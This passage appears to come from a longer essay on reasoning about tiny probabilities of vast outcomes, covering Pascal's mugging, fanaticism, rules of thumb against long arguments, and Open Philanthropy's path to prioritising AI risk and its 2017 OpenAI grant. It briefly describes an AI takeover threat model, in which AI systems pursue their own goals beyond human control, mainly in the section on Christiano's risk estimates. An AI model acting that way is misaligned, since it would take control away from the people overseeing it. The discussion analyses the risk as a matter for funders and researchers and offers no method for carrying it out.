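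Karnofsky also criticizes a line of reasoning that makes such offers look attractive. Some people avoid assigning probabilities below one in a million because they don't want to be overconfident. If a charity says that a donation will save 10⁵⁰ lives, they conclude that it saves at least 10⁴⁴ in expectation, so their attempt to avoid overconfidence makes them very confident of a bizarre conclusion. Karnofsky would hesitate to bet at a million to one that no flying spaghetti monster is behind his head, because he could lose so much money, but that doesn't mean the chance of a monster is as high as one in a million. Nor can anyone assign that probability to each of two million mutually exclusive claims, since the probabilities would add up to 2.

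### The trilemma

Tiny chances of vast benefits are hard to judge even when the probabilities are reliable. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 per cent. He keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each swap looks excellent, but after accepting 50,000 of them she dies that night, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that had less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working.

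Anyone who ranks such gambles has to accept one of three unattractive positions:

- **Recklessness** means giving up any certain good, however great, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough one.
- **Timidity** means sometimes refusing a tiny fall in probability, however much the prize increases.
- **Intransitivity** means thinking each ticket better than the one before, but not thinking the last better than the first.

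A fixed limit on large claims is timid, because once an argument reaches the limit, a larger prize adds no weight and can't compensate for even a slight fall in probability. Karnofsky's version is also timid when the probabilities are guesses. But the devil's probabilities are exact, and Karnofsky would accept reliable tiny chances, so he seems to be reckless in that case unless he also adopts an upper bound on value. A foundation that compares projects two at a time could end up with intransitive preferences, as the delegates in a moral parliament can.

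Karnofsky could say that his limit on guesses only corrects for error. That is a good answer to the mugger, who provides no new evidence when he names a larger number and may become less believable. It works less well against Wiblin's example, because the discovery of the galaxies is well supported and gives the donor no reason to trust the space charity less. If she thought the charity's work had some fixed chance of mattering, its expected value should grow with the size of the universe. A limit that prevents this is timid, and she needs a reason to accept it.

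Beckstead and Thomas think timidity has serious costs. Suppose a raffle offers a 10 per cent chance of winning a prize that saves 1,000 lives. Somebody changes the prize so that it usually saves 10,000 lives, but 1 per cent of the time saves only 999. After 1,000 changes of this kind, the prize usually saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, but 1 per cent of the time saves nobody. Each change looks like a clear improvement, but a timid person may have to say that the final raffle is no better than the original.

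If timidity comes from an upper bound on the total value of the world, good lives in distant galaxies could also bring the total so close to the bound that ending poverty on Earth would hardly matter. A foundation could avoid this by counting only the difference its own grants make, though that approach also has critics. It could instead ignore probabilities below a threshold such as one in 100,000, but a chance just above the threshold could still outweigh any certain good, while one just below it would count for almost nothing.

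Recklessness also has consequences that are hard to accept. Suppose a game offers a one-half chance of 2 units of value, a one-quarter chance of 4, a one-eighth chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Someone who maximizes expected value would prefer playing the game to any prize it can give, and after winning she would always want to exchange her winnings for another turn. Beckstead and Thomas also argue that reckless people would pursue any chance of an infinite benefit. A future civilization might spend nearly all its resources on research into infinite value when it could have built a utopia.

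Moral uncertainty makes recklessness harder to avoid. If someone maximizes expected value across moral theories, even a little credence in a reckless theory makes her choices reckless, because that theory sets no upper limit on value.

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) accepts recklessness, which it calls fanaticism. Wilkinson imagines a donor who can spend $2,000 either to save one person from malaria for certain or to fund research with a minute chance of creating infinitely many happy lives, and he thinks the research is the better choice. He doubts the intuition that saving the person is better because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, many respondents thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

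One of his arguments concerns events the donor can't affect. Suppose she thinks a particular long shot is no better than a sure benefit, but she is very unsure how good life was in the ancient Indus Valley. If she cares about the total value of everything that ever happens, that total is uncertain whichever option she chooses. If she is unsure enough about the Indus Valley, the long shot can give her at least as good a chance as the sure benefit of reaching any given total, and a better chance of reaching some. She should then prefer the long shot. Yet she knows that if she learned the truth about the Indus Valley, whatever it was, she would again think the long shot no better. She could avoid this inconsistency by letting known facts about the ancient past change her ranking, but Wilkinson finds that absurd too.

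The argument depends on a particular, very wide kind of uncertainty about the past, and Wilkinson's donor also knows the probabilities of her options. His case gives a funder some reason to take a one-in-a-billion chance seriously when that probability is well supported, but not when somebody has made it up.

### Whether AI risk is such a case

Many people who work on AI risk think this debate barely applies to them, because the probabilities they give aren't tiny. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked Karnofsky to note on his 2014 technical page that it considered the risk it was working on highly probable. Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk rose to more than 10 per cent in 2022, and even the superforecasters who answered his questions put it at 1 per cent.

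Some current estimates are much higher. Paul Christiano, who warned against brittle arguments in 2013 and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He began by saying that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He reportedly put the risk for the coming year at about 10 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). His figure for three years was close to 50 per cent if AI companies fail to take proactive steps, according to *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026).

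With probabilities like these, the case for reducing the risk doesn't depend on astronomical numbers. Even a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills a billion people amounts to ten million expected deaths, without counting future generations. Cluster thinkers can accept this argument too. Karnofsky wrote that a chance of success can justify an action even if nobody can measure that chance precisely, as long as it is robustly above some level. He also endorsed the rule of thumb that people should take precautions against the most threatening risks they can think of.

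The dispute is then mostly about robustness. Christiano's figures are one expert's judgment, and his view has changed a great deal. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) described him as having long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and be made safe. His change of mind may be a sensible response to new evidence, but it also suggests his estimate could change a lot again. He is also uncertain about the remedies. Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) reported his view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

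A large risk also doesn't mean that one grant is likely to reduce it. Suppose $10 billion of safety work would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills eight billion people from 10 to 9 per cent. On average, each $1 million would lower it by one in a million, which saves 8,000 lives in expectation. The chance that a particular grant prevents the catastrophe is tiny, but it is a share of the one-point reduction from the full $10 billion. Unlike the mugger's promise, that reduction is open to investigation, for example by testing whether the methods work on current models.

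The funder also has to know whether the grant helps at all. Suppose it has a 51 per cent chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 49 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected benefit falls from 8,000 lives saved to 160. If the odds are the other way round, the grant leads to 160 more deaths in expectation. Doubling the number of people a catastrophe would kill doubles both figures, but it doesn't help the funder work out which one is right.

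## Rules of thumb against long arguments, and whether they entrench convention

A funder who can't tell whether a long argument is right can still adopt a rule about when to act on such arguments. Several writers have proposed such rules for people who take unusual ideas seriously. The rules may prevent some disasters, but they may also lead people to dismiss strange arguments that are correct.

### A bet on the world

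In March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, about a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything. With some caveats, Bankman-Fried said he would play, and he defended playing repeatedly. Each round raises the expected value by 2 per cent, because 0.51 × 2 is 1.02. After ten rounds the expected value is 22 per cent higher, but the chance that anyone is left is about 1 in 840.

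FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud over the misuse of customers' deposits. Chappell (2026), in *The train to crazy town*, treats the fraud as a further step in the same reasoning. But the interview shows only how Bankman-Fried answered a hypothetical question, not why he misused the deposits, and people who have never heard of expected value also commit fraud. The bet is still a good test of the rules, because most people are sure they shouldn't play but find it hard to say which step of the argument is wrong.

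### Refusing arguments one can't refute

The blogger Scott Alexander refuses to act on some arguments even when he can't find anything wrong with them. He explains in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* that when he was young, Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric book about ancient history convinced him completely. The critics' rebuttals then convinced him just as completely, and so did the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped switching sides only after he read other eccentric historians, whose theories seemed equally well proven but contradicted one another. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should believe the professors of archaeology.

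Alexander's reasoning applies Bayes' rule. If true and false arguments in some field are equally likely to convince him, finding one convincing is no evidence that it is true, and he should keep his prior. If true arguments convinced him 90 per cent of the time and false ones 30 per cent, finding one convincing would triple the odds that it was true. So the case for the rule of thumb depends on how well a person can tell good arguments from bad ones in that field, and Alexander still trusts his judgment on most subjects. A donor who read her first persuasive essay about AI last week has more reason to follow the rule of thumb than someone who has studied AI for ten years.

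Alexander thinks people without this habit are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky. But they are the only ones who can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong. Refusing to engage doesn't help people who are still undecided. In *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*, Alexander recalls that as a teenager he was impressed by claims that some underwater formations were ancient ruins. He looked for the sceptics' answer and found mockery and appeals to historians' authority.

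### Common sense as a starting point

Many questions have no recognized experts to defer to. In *Common sense as a prior* (2013), Nick Beckstead proposed a more general rule, that you should believe what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and were trying to be accurate. He suggests the top 10 per cent of people with an Ivy League education or its equivalent as a rough stand-in for this coalition. He looks for signs of trustworthiness that many people would accept, such as success in a competitive field, because people tend to be most impressed by those who share their blind spots.

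This rule allows someone to disagree with prevailing opinion if she has evidence that would change the minds of those who hold it. Beckstead recommends testing this by trying to convince them, which is different from beating them in an argument. For example, the world's cleverest creationist could easily beat an ordinary student in a debate about evolution. The student should hardly change his mind, because he knows that other people could win the same debate for either side.

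Beckstead accepts that common sense is often wrong, but he thinks anyone who sets it aside needs a reason to believe they are less likely to be wrong. He considers his rule weakest for bets that could gain a lot, could lose little and would show a result within a reasonable time, and he would make a few such bets without persuading anyone first. A small grant for an unusual vaccine design might qualify, but a grant to prevent an AI catastrophe probably wouldn't, because the funder may never learn whether it worked.

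It can be hard to find out what trustworthy people really think. Wei Dai, a commenter on Beckstead's post, gave the example of BD+, a copy-protection system for Blu-ray discs. An analyst expected it to last ten years, and several film studios chose Blu-ray partly because of it. Somebody broke it about a month after the first protected discs came out. Dai suspected that most cryptographers privately thought such systems were hopeless, but that the consultants the studios could ask had reasons not to say so. Beckstead replied that common sense got this case wrong, and that the executives may not have been able to do better.

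Yudkowsky objected in the same discussion that people can choose an elite to suit their conclusions. He thought AI researchers were very poorly motivated to think well about making advanced AI safe, so he would give their views on it little weight, but he knew others might call that cherry-picking. He was happy to start from elite opinion and let later evidence overturn it. Beckstead answered that people should choose their signs of trustworthiness in advance and stick to them. That would prevent some abuse, but a foundation could still get different advice about its AI grant from computer scientists, heads of state and successful investors.

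### Convenient conclusions and the danger of maximizing

Gregory Lewis distrusts conclusions that are too convenient. In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, he imagines Oliver, who says that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor replies that she cares about human welfare, Oliver says the opera is best for that too. Two goals can be related without having the same best option. People who run fast also tend to throw far, but the fastest sprinter is rarely the best discus thrower. Athletes train for one event at the expense of the other, and among the many people who run almost as fast, somebody probably throws further. Oliver more likely started with his love of opera and looked for reasons to support it.

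Lewis saw the same pattern among effective altruists. Some came to believe that the distant future matters most, and then concluded that the poverty or animal charities they already supported were also the best way to improve it. They dismissed direct work on the distant future as speculative, but didn't check whether their own charities' effects on it were less speculative. Lewis admits he used to argue this way. An AI researcher who concludes that the most profitable research is also the best for safety should be suspicious of that conclusion for the same reason.

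This rule often works against convention, because it makes people question what they are already doing. But Oliver could be biased and still be right, and Lewis warns that people who are too quick to dismiss others as biased may entrench their own beliefs. Agreement between two goals is also less surprising when there are few options to choose from or the goals are closely related.

Two months before FTX collapsed, Karnofsky gave a broader warning in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*. Someone who maximizes one thing has to put everything else aside for it, which he calls a terrible idea unless they are really sure it is the right thing. Effective altruists try to maximize the good they do, but they can't reliably define or measure it. Some think a future with more people would be better, others think nearly the opposite, and the two groups would be enemies if they pursued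 their goals without restraint.

Karnofsky also worried about honesty. If 80 per cent of the utilitarians in the movement thought their theory required honesty and 20 per cent thought it didn't, he expected the minority to make the whole community unusually untrustworthy, which might make honesty seem less worthwhile to everyone else. He thought effective altruists mostly avoided such problems because they were reasonable people with a mixture of values, and that their ideas did little to prevent them. After FTX collapsed, he was less confident that effective altruists were avoiding these problems.

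An obvious reply is that anyone who maximizes correctly will value trust, because it helps with almost any goal. Karnofsky mostly agrees, but he points out that spreading a goal can set it back if many of the people who adopt it pursue it badly. One commenter thought the pressure to maximize was weaker than the pressure towards moderation, because people want to be liked, live normal lives and avoid embarrassing their friends. That is probably true of most people, but a single reckless person who controls billions of dollars can do a lot of harm.

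### Keeping ordinary moral rules

Another way to limit the harm is to refuse to lie, steal or use violence even when a calculation favours it. Chappell thinks such calculations are usually mistaken and that people can't tell when their own is one of the exceptions. Suppose one calculation in ten is correct and acting on it does 10 units of good, while acting on each of the other nine does 5 units of harm. Someone who acts on all ten does a net 35 units of harm, although every calculation looked favourable. Chappell would break the usual rule only where common sense recognizes an exception, such as lying to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is.

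Chappell doesn't think rejecting utilitarianism would solve the problem. Most philosophers who believe in moral constraints let people break them when enough is at stake, and someone who fears human extinction thinks the stakes are enormous. He thinks people who fear AI should reject violence against AI companies because they have good reason to believe it would make things worse.

This rule can also protect injustice. People who hid escaped slaves broke the law and often offended their neighbours. If they had made only the exceptions their neighbours accepted, many would have turned the fugitives away.

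### The charge of conformity

Chappell names slavery, homophobia and factory farming as moral disasters that conventional thinking has allowed. He argues that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the present generation were the first without such blind spots.

Relying on educated opinion doesn't solve this. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilization in *Buck v. Bell*, with only one justice dissenting. A law student who had researched the history commented on Alexander's essay that nearly everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments. Beckstead's rule could easily have led someone in 1927 to support sterilization, because many respected people did. Alexander's rule would have helped someone who distrusted clever arguments for operating on people against their will, but not someone who deferred to the experts, as Alexander did about archaeology.

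In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky argues against what he calls modest epistemology, the view that people should hardly ever trust their own judgment over that of experts or the majority. He agrees with Karnofsky that an amateur shouldn't expect to beat the stock market, where people can profit by correcting a wrong price. Most institutions don't offer outsiders a way to profit from correcting mistakes. Yudkowsky thought the Bank of Japan kept its monetary policy far too tight for years, for example, and people outside the bank who saw the mistake had no way to profit by fixing it. He therefore decides case by case how far to trust experts, based on what they would gain by getting the question right.

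This weakens Karnofsky's analogy between financial markets and unfamiliar subjects. An AI company may lose customers if it slows down for safety, so its decision to keep going is poor evidence that the danger is small. Beckstead's rule is less vulnerable because he lets people disagree with prevailing opinion for reasons that trustworthy people would accept, and bad incentives could be one such reason. A commenter on *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot* agreed with Yudkowsky's thesis but found it fairly obvious, and had never met anyone as modest as the people Yudkowsky was attacking.

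In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people make their caution sound more scientific than it is by calling it an outside view. He had heard the term used for, among other things, counting how often similar events had happened, extrapolating a trend, deferring to a large group and feeling that an idea sounded like science fiction. It originally meant comparison with a well-chosen set of past cases, which has good evidence behind it. Kokotajlo thought people were treating that evidence as support for everything else on the list, and guessed that only about 20 per cent of uses involved such a set. He wanted people to drop the term and name the method they were using. One reviewer thought this went too far, because people misuse many useful words and a listener can just ask what the speaker means.

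Kokotajlo's complaint applies to cluster thinking too, because GiveWell's 2014 post groups expert opinion, historical records and regression to normality together as outside views. Forecasting research supports comparing past cases and pooling opinions, but gives little support to the idea that an unusual action needs stronger evidence. Karnofsky's own history also counts against that idea, since the important ideas he at first resisted included worries about global catastrophes, the greater value of aid in poor countries, and the gains from letting more people move for work. But nobody has counted the bad ideas that the same caution helped him avoid.

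### Chappell's distinction

Chappell wants to avoid being a dupe, who accepts any argument he can't refute, or a dogmatist, who accepts nothing unconventional. He therefore sorts speculative arguments by what acting on them would involve. He welcomes arguments that widen people's options or protect against more kinds of moral disaster, such as the case for spending some money on shrimp welfare or the long-term future. He would discuss but not act on an argument if acting on it would narrow people's options and expose them to disaster, or would mean breaking important norms. His examples include double-or-nothing bets with the world at stake, putting people into machines that give them pleasant experiences, and stealing to give to charity. He doesn't object to an action just because it seems strange, but he takes it as a warning sign if the action seems atrocious.

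He combines this with worldview diversification, so a wrongly included worldview gets only a small share. He admits that deciding which worldviews are credible requires judgment.

Some AI proposals are easy to sort this way. Research on a neglected safety method usually adds options, and sabotaging a rival company's computers breaks an important norm. But many serious proposals add some options and limit others. An international halt to training more powerful models would give researchers more time and preserve the option of never building a system that people can't control. It would also require governments to monitor data centres and perhaps punish countries that refused to take part, and those powers might be hard to take back. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, lets outside researchers study it and prevents one company from controlling it, but nobody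 can recall the weights if criminals find a dangerous use for them.

Supporters and opponents of either proposal can claim to be protecting people's options, depending on whose options they count and over what period. It helps to compare how easily each decision could be undone. Governments could let a one-year halt expire, whereas publishing a model is permanent. But even a short halt could close off options if a less careful country used the year to take the lead. The funder would have to estimate how likely that is, which requires the speculative reasoning she hoped to avoid.

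Chappell's ban on breaking norms holds up better. Suppose a campaigner considers faking a model's test results to frighten politicians into passing a good safety law. She can tell that this is a lie without forecasting AI progress.

### When normal opinion changes

The basic argument that AI systems might take control from humans has hardly changed since 2012, when most people would have found the worry eccentric. In 2013, Beckstead wrote that even if trustworthy people knew more about the effective altruism and LessWrong communities, they would not take them seriously enough to justify high confidence in many of the communities' more unusual views. By 2023, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In 2026, prominent scientists and official outlets openly discuss the danger of a takeover.

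A foundation that declines to fund anything most respectable people find bizarre would have rejected an AI grant in 2012 and might approve the same grant in 2026. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because opinion has changed partly in response to evidence from far more capable systems. The results of Beckstead's rule also depend less on the date than those of a simple rule against strange ideas, because he asks what people would believe if they had the relevant evidence. A funder in 2012 could have explained the argument to people who had never heard it, though she couldn't have shown them the AI systems of 2026.

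Waiting for opinion to change can reduce how much a funder achieves. Very few people worked on the problem in 2012, so one more researcher might have made a large difference. By the time a concern seems normal, other funders tend to be paying for the most obvious work already. A funder who waits may also become too easy to persuade, because once people respect a concern, a weak proposal for addressing it can seem normal too.

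A commenter in the forum discussion *ingroup deference* preferred to judge groups by their record. The commenter argued that people should defer more to effective altruists because they had been unusually open to possibilities that sounded like science fiction, and more of these had come true over the past decade. The 2022 forecasting tournament partly supports this, because both its superforecasters and its specialists expected too little progress in AI. But someone who correctly predicted that AI would improve quickly may still be wrong about how to make it safe.

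## How Open Philanthropy came to prioritize AI risk

Karnofsky, an advocate of cluster thinking, publicly rejected the leading AI safety charity in 2012 and made AI risk a priority at Open Philanthropy in 2016. He published his reasons both times, so outsiders can check how he reached each decision.

### The 2012 critique

Karnofsky first heard about AI risk in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, from supporters of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a June blog post (GiveWell 2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he didn't see the institute as a strong opportunity for donors. He felt unqualified to judge its ideas, and it mattered most to him that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed them.

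In 2012 Karnofsky set out at length on LessWrong his objections to the Singularity Institute, which wanted to work out how to give a superintelligent AI goals that suit humans before anybody built one. He put the chance of catastrophe from switching on such an AI at more than 90 per cent, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design and its builders thought the safety argument airtight. A small mistake in the goals, the proof or the system's model of the world could be fatal, he argued, and the builders would have had no chance to test their theory first.

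Karnofsky also thought advanced AI might not need goals at all. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. He called software like this a "tool", as opposed to an "agent", which carries out the action it selects. Nearly all existing software worked as a tool, and he expected that advanced AI could too. He argued that the institute was encouraging the more dangerous approach by concentrating on agents. He also gave a probability of over 90 per cent that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or unimportant.

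Karnofsky thought the institute's research would most likely have no effect, but that if it did affect the risk of human extinction, it would increase the risk rather than reduce it.

His other reasons were outside-view arguments. The institute had few impressive achievements, did little to test its own abilities, and had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Some supporters replied that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. Karnofsky rejected this as a form of Pascal's mugging and noted that the institute's most prominent figures rejected it too.

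Several perspectives therefore favored declining, which is the kind of agreement a cluster thinker looks for, but they weren't independent. Karnofsky guessed that experts ignored the institute because they had seen something like his point about tools and agents. He was treating their silence as support for the same argument he used to explain it.

### Why he changed his mind

Karnofsky explained his reversal in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, which Open Philanthropy published in 2016. In 2012 he had assumed that every important subject has experts, and that if they ignored an argument, they probably had a good answer to it. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in machine learning. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's questions, or worried about seeming unserious, but didn't necessarily have concrete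 reasons to dismiss the questions.

A better test came in 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before its release and thought it made much the same case as the institute, only more carefully. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it, but it got a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that giving AI the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky read the critics and found them unconvincing, and he saw no AI researcher make his own argument about tools. Reports from a conference on AI risk in early 2015 finally persuaded him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined didn't exist.

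Bayes' rule shows how much a failed prediction like this can change a belief. Suppose he had been 80 per cent sure that experts had strong counterarguments. Suppose he also gave the book a 10 per cent chance of a good reception if they did, and a 60 per cent chance if they didn't. The good reception would cut his confidence from 80 to 40 per cent. These numbers are invented, but his account has the same structure. His belief about why experts were silent led him to expect a poor reception, and the book was received well.

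He also had technical reasons. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning produced systems whose workings were extremely hard to inspect, so users might not be able to check a tool's reasoning, as he had hoped they could. He had known about both possibilities in 2012 but thought them unlikely.

Karnofsky's view of speculative reasoning had also changed more generally as he read more history. He used to think that good ideas came almost entirely from trying things, seeing what happened and adjusting. But the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, for example, had argued from simple principles for abolishing slavery, equal rights for women and decriminalizing homosexual acts when many people found such conclusions repugnant. Famous thinkers are a sample biased in favor of this kind of reasoning, because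 people forget most of those whose simple principles led to foolish conclusions. Karnofsky acknowledged this bias when discussing the history of science, though he thought it didn't explain everything he had found.

He still considers it unwise to act on an argument just because it has no obvious flaw. But he said he would now investigate such arguments sooner and be slower to treat a lack of expert support as evidence against them.

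Karnofsky took nine years from first hearing the argument about AI risk to make it a priority. Because he was cautious about uncertain arguments, he had relied on an outside view that was itself very uncertain. He eventually concluded that no academic field was responsible for the question, so there were no experts whose silence could be taken as a judgment on it.

### The evidence in 2016

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016), Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI would qualify, for example, if it did the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, without human help and at a similar cost. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more. He considered that figure moderately robust and was highly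 confident that a thorough investigation would give at least 1 per cent.

| Evidence | What it suggested | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A 2014 survey of AI researchers | A 10 per cent chance of AI that can do most human professions by 2024 (median answer) or 2034 (mean) | Respondents probably answered off the cuff |
| Trends in computing power | Affordable computers might already match the brain's raw processing power, or could within 20 years | Processing power reveals little about what AI will be able to do |
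| Months of work by six researchers on AI's main unsolved problems | A chance of 10 per cent or more within 20 years | All were early in their careers, and three were Karnofsky's close friends |
| Confidential conversations with 25 other AI researchers | Fewer strong sceptics than expected | Most had spent little time on the question |

Karnofsky said he put much more weight on the six researchers' discussions than on the survey or the trends. The researchers had looked for obstacles that would clearly take decades to overcome and hadn't found any. They thought it possible that progress on a fairly small number of problems would let AI match or surpass humans in many fields.

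He also explained why this wasn't another Pascal's mugging. He was willing to go below 10 per cent, and would have done so if the researchers had come back with a longer and more varied list of obstacles. He was also willing to give low probabilities to other technologies, such as 5 per cent or less for meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within 20 years. This fits his 2014 rule that the limit on an argument's weight should rise as the argument becomes more robust.

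The final step looks more like sequence thinking. In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky wrote that the foundation was working within an expected-value framework. He thought the stakes were high enough to outweigh a 90 per cent chance that the work wouldn't be relevant within 20 years. He also judged the cause highly neglected and had come to believe that researchers could do useful technical work on it right away.

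He knew the foundation could do harm. Drawing attention to the risk might lead to exaggerated news reports and then to premature regulation, which he thought would probably be counterproductive at the time. It might also turn AI researchers against the subject. His remedy was to seek a lot of advice, especially from technical experts, before making major grants.

The foundation asked 35 AI researchers for a conversation, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and 25 had taken part by the time he wrote. Only a couple were highly sceptical, but a few prominent researchers who he thought might be sceptical had declined. If two of the 25 were strong sceptics, their share was 8 per cent. If all ten researchers who had not taken part were also strong sceptics, the share across the whole group would be 34 per cent. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the missing conversations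 could affect the result.

### Whether the evidence was independent

The four kinds of evidence were less separate than they look in a table. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the surveys and the computing trends for the foundation, had been executive director of the Singularity Institute in 2012, when Karnofsky criticized the charity. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* and co-wrote the 2014 survey. Daniel Dewey, who mapped the field for the foundation, had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and been a research associate of the renamed Singularity Institute.

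The three close friends among the six researchers were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, whom Karnofsky had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. Amodei and Steinhardt had already joined him at a 2013 meeting to discuss the institute's strategy, according to *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Coefficient Giving's own report on the cause. They had also helped shape his method. In his 2014 technical companion to the post on cluster thinking, Karnofsky thanked both of them, along with Nick Beckstead and Jared Kaplan, for substantial help.

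None of this means that they were wrong. Very few people had thought hard about the question in 2016, and most of those who had knew one another. Some of the evidence also came from outside this circle, since most of the researchers who answered the survey had no connection with the foundation, and the growth in computer speed didn't depend on the group's opinions. But Karnofsky gave these sources little weight. He relied most on the people closest to him, because only they had been willing to discuss the problem in such detail.

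He admitted that the foundation might be in an "echo chamber" with its advisers and with effective altruists. He shared a house with Beckstead, and he thought his changing social circle had been a real but relatively minor influence on him. People are poor judges of such influences on themselves. A stricter cluster thinker might have counted the whole network as one perspective and asked how much support was left without it. That would have left the survey, the reception of Bostrom's book and the short list of actual counterarguments, which still make a respectable case for studying the problem but a weaker one for making it a top priority.

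### The research that came afterwards

Over the next few years, researchers at Open Philanthropy tried to make the forecasts more rigorous. Ajeya Cotra compared the computing power needed to train a very capable AI system with several biological quantities, such as the amount of computation a human brain does over a lifetime, and estimated when somebody would be able to afford it. She used findings from Joe Carlsmith's earlier report on how much computation the brain performs. If he was wrong, her forecast would be wrong too, so the two reports count as one line of evidence.

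Other reports started from different information. Tom Davidson used what he called semi-informative priors, estimating the chances of such AI only from how long people had been trying to build it and how often comparable efforts succeed. David Roodman fitted a mathematical model to thousands of years of world economic growth, which had sped up over the long run. Davidson also examined whether AI could make growth accelerate again. In 2021 Karnofsky drew on these reports in a summary for general readers, arguing that transformative AI was a serious possibility within the century.

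Davidson's priors and Roodman's economic data don't depend on how the brain works, so they provided some independent support. But the same foundation chose the questions and paid for the research. All this work came after the foundation made AI a priority in 2016, so it can't have caused that decision. The reports could have led the foundation to reverse it, but by then the foundation had hired staff and made grants on the assumption that the decision was right, which is a reason to look for reviewers who had no stake in it.

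### How the forecasts look in late 2026

Half of the 20 years in Karnofsky's forecast have passed, and AI hasn't yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. But his forecast was "at least 10 per cent by 2036", so neither outcome would prove it wrong. The survey's median answer can't be called wrong either, because respondents gave only a 10 per cent chance that AI able to do most human professions would arrive by 2024, and it didn't.

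More specific expectations are easier to check, and most turned out too cautious. In 2012 Karnofsky thought tools should be the default picture of advanced AI, but AI companies now compete to build agents that carry out long tasks on their own. In 2016 he believed logical reasoning was hard to integrate into neural networks, but in 2025 AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His 10 per cent was a minimum, and progress since suggests a higher figure would have been reasonable. Superforecasters give later dates for artificial general intelligence, but that is a more demanding milestone, so their forecasts are compatible with a higher figure.

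So the switch in 2016 looks right about the importance of the subject, and the earlier scepticism looks costly.

### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 the foundation announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other member, oversee work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that the case for the grant depended mainly on this partnership, though it expected the money alone to do some good.

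The foundation thought a few companies at the forefront of AI would have far more influence than groups that only studied the risks, especially if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. It saw OpenAI and DeepMind as the two leading candidates. A close relationship with one of them might lead to more safety research, make the subject respectable and let the foundation react to events it couldn't predict. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week.

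This reasoning has some of the strengths of cluster thinking, because it didn't require an exact forecast and the partnership could be useful in many different futures. But the foundation's judgment that OpenAI was one of the two leading organizations relied largely on its technical advisers, two of whom, Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers. They also lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this in its announcement, which let readers discount the advice but didn't give the foundation a second opinion from someone with no connection to OpenAI.

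The announcement also left out the most obvious way the grant could do harm, which was that $30 million could speed up the development of dangerous systems. A year earlier, Karnofsky had warned that institutions racing to deploy powerful AI might neglect precautions. The published summary covered only the question of whether OpenAI's plan to distribute AI widely was wise, though the foundation may have privately discussed whether the grant would speed up development.

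The size of the grant drew criticism at once. Hoffman, in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that it was larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI wanted the endorsement of people known for worrying about AI more than it wanted their money. If so, the grant could have made OpenAI look safer without making it safer.

Open Philanthropy's $30 million was still almost a quarter of the money OpenAI says it received. According to *Non-profit motives*, that total was only about $130 million of the $1 billion its founders had announced. Elon Musk, its best-known early backer, gave about $38 million (Legum 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise more.

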